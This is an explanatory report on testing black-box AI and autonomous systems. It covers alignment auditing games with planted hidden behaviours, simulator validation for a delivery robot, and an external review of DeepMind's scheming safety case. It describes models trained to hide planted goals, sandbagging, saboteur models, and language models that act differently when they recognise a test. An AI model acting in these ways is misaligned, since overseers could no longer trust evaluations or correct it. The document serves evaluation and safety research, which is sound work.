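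People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun in which AI agents replaced the teams. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

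Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Access to internals? | Success |
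|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Unusual prompts, such as starting the model's answer for it | No | About 35% |
| The same kinds of prompt, with a second AI writing many of them | No | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards "honesty" | Yes | 22.3% |

More access did not reliably help. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had received the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points when they had received the stronger training. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training.

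Some of the failures came from how the investigator used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask a model to continue raw text, it never did. The "honesty" tool made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up on them. The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool works with a particular investigator, here Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. A more capable investigator might get more out of the internal tools.

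Allowing ten guesses per model also hides false alarms, which a game that includes harmless models can reveal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. They classified only one correctly and accused all three harmless models. When they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly, which is still no better than chance.

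Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a better result. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified three saboteurs and two harmless models. Coin tosses would get all five right only 3% of the time. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and the automated agent alone caught only one of them.

### How planted drivers differ from real ones

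Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on that behaviour alone. A driver that emerged gradually during ordinary training may leave fainter traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters by using seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models. Within each set, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often.

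How easily four internal tools found a quirk still varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into a model's ordinary training, and usually much harder when the model had learned them by imitating another model. The tools' success rate on a benchmark may therefore depend as much on how the researchers planted the quirks as on how good the tools are.

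Some drivers are also easier to find than others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in medical language models. It found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When it could only query the models, it did best on those that tended to mention the bias in their own text (a correlation of 0.79). A system with a hidden driver may never mention it.

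A company can still run a small trial. A colleague makes several copies of the hiring system and adds a secret instruction to some of them, such as to favour applicants who mention rowing. The testers apply their usual procedure to every copy without knowing what the instruction is or which copies have it. If they miss the rowing preference, or report one in an untouched copy, the procedure needs improving. If they find it, they have passed an easy test, because a quirk planted by instruction can also show up in unrelated answers. Szablewski and colleagues found that such quirks appeared in up to 12.5% of unrelated answers, compared with at most 1% for those planted by their seven training methods.

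## Validating the model in realistic conditions and deciding how far to rely on it

A decision model that has passed systematic tests must still predict what the system does in real use. Live tests give the best evidence, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers do much of this testing in a simulator.

### Why a simulator needs a decision model

Porter and colleagues describe a catch-22 that testers face at this stage. They can't confirm that a simulator includes the features that matter to a black box until they know what those features are. But they can't go straight to live tests, because they need simulated results to show that a live test would be safe enough.

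Wojton and Porter (2020), in *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, give the example of a system that uses the angle of a gun barrel to judge whether something is a threat. If the simulator draws every barrel at the same angle, testers will never see a change in angle alter the system's judgement. The results would then be misleading even if the simulator modelled the sensors' physics perfectly.

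Some military programmes have tried to reproduce every feature of a test range by scanning it with lasers and rebuilding it in the simulator. According to Porter and colleagues, this takes a great deal of effort, and the simulation may run slower than real time. A single range also contains only a little of the world's variety, and the simulation will lack any feature the range lacks, such as a cliff.

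### Alternating simulation and live tests

Porter and colleagues propose a gradual way out of the circle. For a delivery robot that has to stop for pedestrians, it could go as follows:

1. The testers obtain a provisional decision model. They build a simulator that varies the causal drivers in this model, along with other features they suspect.
2. They run the robot's actual software in the simulator and compare its behaviour with the decision model's predictions.
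3. If the results are good enough, a safety official permits a few live tests under tight limits, such as walking pace on a closed street with a dummy pedestrian.
4. The testers run these live tests and then reproduce the same scenes in the simulator.
5. They correct the decision model or the simulator, whichever was wrong, and ask for slightly wider limits.

Each live test checks both the decision model and the simulator, so the testers have three results to compare.

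| Decision model and simulator | Simulator and live test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Both are adequate in this condition |
| Disagree | Agree | The decision model is wrong |
| Agree | Disagree | Both leave out something that matters in reality |
| Disagree | Disagree, but the decision model predicted the live result | The simulator misrepresents something |

These explanations are only likely, since two errors can cancel each other out.

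During the live tests, something other than the untested software has to prevent accidents. The US Air Force has been developing a program called TACE, which takes control of an autonomous aircraft that enters a forbidden condition, such as being outside its permitted area. Without such a program, a human operator can stand by with a remote control, but only if the task leaves enough time to intervene.

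Once the testers trust the simulator in some conditions, they can use the decision model to cover the most situations, because its predictions take little computation. They can then check a sample of those predictions in the simulator, and a sample of the simulator's results in live tests. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) gives official advice on verifying, validating and accrediting the simulator.

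The procedure works only for features that vary on the test street or in the simulator. If neither has a steep drop, their results can agree in every round without the testers learning what the robot does at one. The testers therefore still need a list, made independently of the procedure, of features that might affect the robot's decisions, and live sites that differ in those features.

### Estimating the mismatch in each condition

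A simulator may be accurate in sunshine but not in snow. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to estimate, separately for each condition, the probability that the simulated results acceptably match reality, a method they call Bayesian discrepancy modelling. In Wojton and Porter's example, the match is acceptable if the simulated and live success rates differ by no more than 10 percentage points.

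Suppose the simulated robot stops for 90% of pedestrians in every kind of weather. The simulator is then within tolerance if the true live rate is between 80% and 100%. The testers start by treating every live rate as equally likely. If the robot stops in *x* of *n* live tests, the probability of a live rate *p* is proportional to

*p*^*x* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*).

The chance that the simulator is within tolerance is the share of this distribution that lies between 0.8 and 1.

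| Condition | Live tests in which the robot stopped | Chance that the simulator is within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 37 of 40 | 98% |
| Rain | 17 of 20 | 63% |
| Snow | 5 of 10 | 1% |
| Fog | No tests | 20% |

The simulator is almost certainly good enough for dry daylight and almost certainly wrong about snow. In rain, the robot stopped in 85% of tests, which is well within tolerance, but 20 tests are too few to be confident. If it had stopped in 85 of 100 tests, the chance that the simulator is good enough for rain would be about 88%. The figure for fog comes entirely from the starting assumption, because the acceptable range covers a fifth of all possible rates, so it is not evidence about the simulator's accuracy in fog.

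The tolerance has to suit the purpose. Ten percentage points may be fine for predicting late deliveries, but here it would allow the robot to miss 20% of pedestrians when the simulator predicts 10%. Percentage points are a poor measure for rare failures. A simulated success rate of 99.9% and a live rate of 90% differ by less than ten points, but the live failures are a hundred times as common.

The simulated and real robots can also fail at the same rate but in different situations. The simulated robot might miss pedestrians in dark coats while the real one misses pedestrians who stand still. To catch this, testers need to replay individual live tests in the simulator and check that the same ones fail.

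### Why recordings are not enough

Recordings of real situations are cheaper than live tests, but they can't respond to what a system does.

Suppose a recording shows a parked van on the right. The robot that made the recording went straight on, but the robot under test moves left to look behind the van. The next frame still shows the view from the original path, so the testers can't find out whether the robot would have noticed a child behind the van. Later frames also don't reflect the robot's own movements. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the recorded path at each step, the chance that the recording still applies after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

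Conversations have the same problem. In a recorded chat, the customer's second message answers the original assistant's question. If the language model under test asks a different question, the customer's recorded answer no longer makes sense.

Testers can still use recordings one step at a time. They show the robot a recorded scene, compare its next action with the decision model's prediction, and then start again with another scene. This doesn't cover situations that the robot's own actions would lead to, such as being stuck between the van and a wall. Porter and colleagues also advise testers to use recordings from the system's own type of sensor, because a neural network may respond differently to data from another camera.

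### Systems that respond to signs of being tested

A test may differ from real use in ways that the system can detect. In an innocent example from Porter and colleagues, the US Air Force has no Chinese stealth fighters to practise against, so it uses its own F-35s as stand-ins. A human pilot can pretend that an F-35 is an enemy, but if an autonomous fighter ignores one, testers can't tell whether the software has failed or has correctly recognised a friendly aircraft. In a modular system, they can change the perception module's output label from "F-35" to the enemy type, but a single large neural network may have no such label.

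Other systems have been designed to behave better in tests. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software switched on the full emissions controls only during the tests. Measurements on the road revealed the problem, which repeating the laboratory test would have missed.

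In both cases, the test setting is itself a cause of the system's behavior. Because it is present in every ordinary test, testers can't separate its effect from the effects of other causes. Suppose a language model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of tasks that look like tests and 8% of tasks that look real. If 95% of the testers' tasks look like tests, they will measure 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 1.4%. The rate in real use will be 8%, about six times as high.

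Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that leading language models can often distinguish tests from real use, well above the rate expected by chance. Some mention the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. Others do not, as Anthropic's auditors found with Claude Opus 4.6. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently because of it, so researchers have tried several ways to find out:

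- They make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real user requests. This removes known signs of testing, but a model may notice others.
- They keep the task the same and vary only the signs of testing. This measures the effect directly, for the signs that they thought of.
- They suppress the activations that seem to represent being tested. In some experiments this made misbehaviour more common, which suggests that the model's recognition of the test had been improving its behaviour. As with other edits to activations, they need random edits for comparison.
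- They monitor the model in real use and compare the results with the tests. This is the most direct check, but any harm it reveals may already have happened.

None of these methods can show that a model never responds to being tested. A tester can only report which signs of testing made no measurable difference, and how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

### What an accreditation should state

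Testers usually seek accreditation for a decision model as part of a wider assurance case. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, ties such a case to a specific operational context and warns that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". For the delivery robot, an accreditation could include the following terms.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict where the robot will stop for pedestrians, so that the city can approve routes |
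| Version | The current software and camera |
| Permitted conditions | Paved streets in dry daylight, at up to 10 kilometres per hour |
| Tolerated error | On each type of street, the live stopping rate is within one percentage point of the prediction |
| Events that cancel it | Retraining, a new sensor, a new class of users, or errors above the tolerated level |
| Latest expiry date | Six months after approval |

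Each of these events can make the evidence out of date. Retraining may change which features the robot responds to, even if its average performance improves. A new sensor changes the information the robot receives, and Porter and colleagues warn that a network tuned closely to one sensor may perform badly with another. A robot that starts delivering to schools instead of offices will meet many more children, who are shorter and more likely to run, even though its software stays the same. The decision model might still be right, but nobody has validated it for children.

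Porter and colleagues point out that a system may also behave differently even though nobody has altered it, because a newer autonomous system may create situations that the older one never encountered in training. The arrival of a second company's robots on the same pavement would therefore be a reason to review the accreditation.

The owner of a system may not know it has changed. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that many applications depend on language models that another company maintains and may update without notice. Traditional certification assumes the approved version stays fixed. The company that rents a language model to rank bookkeepers could ask for a fixed version in its contract. It could also rerun the same test applications every week and suspend the accreditation if the rankings change.

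After a cancellation, testers can first repeat the tests that best separated the decision model from its rivals, and may not have to start from nothing. But Porter and colleagues saw no way to make retesting thorough, cheap and quick at once, and suggested matching the amount of retesting to the risk.

Systems that keep learning in use would need constant retesting. Porter and colleagues advised the Pentagon not to pursue them. They preferred to collect new experiences from all units, retrain at intervals and test each update before release. If a programme used continuous learning anyway, they proposed that users run quick checks on critical behaviour, experts run more detailed checks less often, and developers occasionally return every unit to the same formally tested version.

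### Inside the tested range and beyond it

Suppose that, according to the decision model, the robot's chance of stopping depends on how strongly a pedestrian contrasts with the background. The testers have validated this relationship for contrasts between 20% and 80%.

Within that range, they can give a predicted stopping rate and a measured error for the version they tested. A combination of conditions can be outside the range even if they tested each condition separately. For example, if they tested the robot in rain and at night, but never on a rainy night, rainy nights are outside the range.

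The model's prediction at a contrast of 18%, just beyond the range, is a reasonable extrapolation if the only change is a small one in a known causal driver and the predictions were accurate near the edge of the range. The testers should say that it is an extrapolation and allow for a larger error. They should also run some live tests before anyone relies on it, because the robot's behaviour might change abruptly at 19%.

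At a contrast of 2%, or in a crowd of people in carnival costumes, the model's predictions are only hypotheses. A predicted failure is still useful, because keeping the robot away from people does little harm if the prediction is wrong, but a predicted success is not a good enough reason to let the robot near them.

How much a new situation differs from the tested ones depends on the features the system uses. Tate wants evidence about a system's reasons, because "the reasons extrapolate to situations that will not be explicitly tested". Tate gives the example of PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car. An analysis of its camera images showed that it almost entirely ignored the road surface and relied on features that indicate where the road is not. A tester who knows this would worry more about a road with no visible verge than about a new kind of asphalt.

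### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. This one dealt with scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm when used inside the company, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
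2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or both of these abilities.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, but rejected several of the argument's inferences.

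The reviewers did not accept that severe harm requires great stealth, and they cited two accidents in response to DeepMind's reasoning that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, the changes went through a trusted route and ordinary controls failed to stop them, so nobody had to hide anything.

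CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss was too small to count as severe harm. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the safety case's reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents rather than sabotage, but if a disastrous mistake can get past review, the same change can presumably get past review when someone makes it deliberately.

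The reviewers also objected to inferring from the test results that the model lacks these abilities. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show them on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in real use. They gave these ratings in words because numerical likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as independent evidence.

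One reason for the weak rating was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Another was that DeepMind had tested the language model largely without the tools, memory and software for breaking a job into steps that it may have in use. These could supply some of the missing abilities, for example by letting the model learn about its surroundings over many sessions. The reviewers listed eleven parts of such a system, including the people who supervise it, and found that the tests covered only the language model.

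The terms of the accreditation were unclear too. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months, but did not specify any measurable change that would make it invalid sooner. Meanwhile, its engineers would be trying to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a product more useful but weaken the argument that the model is incapable.

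DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. It had also listed several weaknesses in its safety case, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or had published it as exploratory research. They applied the standard for approving a model, which is harsh for a research paper. Either way, they had good grounds to reject the inference that a model that does poorly on a set of tasks will lack the ability in use.

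### Options when there is no adequate model

Sometimes testers can't obtain a decision model, or the one they have keeps failing. Porter and colleagues consider it unacceptable to go ahead with an unknown risk, but the people responsible for the system still have several options.

| Option | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower use | Fewer kinds of situation to test | Someone has to notice when the system leaves the permitted conditions |
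| Supervised introduction | Evidence from real situations before the system has full control | Slow, and limited to the situations that arise |
| Monitoring | A way to stop some failures as they happen | It misses dangers that nobody specified |
| Redesign | A system that testers can understand | Cost, delay and perhaps worse performance |
| Accepting a stated risk | The benefits of the system now | The average may hide a dangerous condition |

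Restricting how a system is used is often the quickest option to arrange. For example, a city could allow the delivery robot only on one campus in daylight. But people have to be able to observe and enforce the limits, so a rule such as "no pedestrians with low contrast" would be useless to an operator.

A system can be introduced under supervision by licensing it in stages, an approach Porter and colleagues borrowed from the training of hospital doctors. Their military example is an autonomous fighter that officials first approve only for reconnaissance. During these flights, the fighter records which targets it would have attacked electronically. If those decisions are good, officials allow electronic attacks, but at first a human must approve each one.

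The fighter never carries out the hypothetical attack, so these records, like other recorded data, don't show how the enemy would have responded or what the fighter would have done next. They are good evidence about single decisions but much weaker evidence about long sequences of decisions.

A monitor works best when the danger is easy to define, such as leaving a permitted area or exceeding a speed limit. The monitor's rule should be simple enough for testers to check. Tate points out that monitors interact with the system's main functions, which adds complexity and requires more testing. For instance, an abrupt stop may be safe on a pavement but dangerous on a level crossing.

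Of these options, only redesign can directly supply the missing decision model. Developers could split a network into modules with readable connections, or replace the part that nobody can predict. Redesign makes the most sense when failures would be severe and testers already know which part is causing the problem.

Accepting a stated risk is different from accepting an unknown one. Sparrow and colleagues note that the military already uses systems containing explosives or other energetic materials after analyses put the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, which is far too low to confirm by testing. Testers usually have no such analysis for a black box, but they can sample from real use and report an upper bound on the average failure rate, along with the conditions the sample barely covered.

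This can be reasonable when failures are mild, visible and easy to correct. The company with the hiring model could let it rank applicants while a recruiter reads a random sample of the applications outside the top five. If the recruiter finds well-qualified people there too often, the company can stop using the rankings and interview those applicants. A city can't undo a collision with a pedestrian, so it has more reason to restrict the robot or send it back for redesign.
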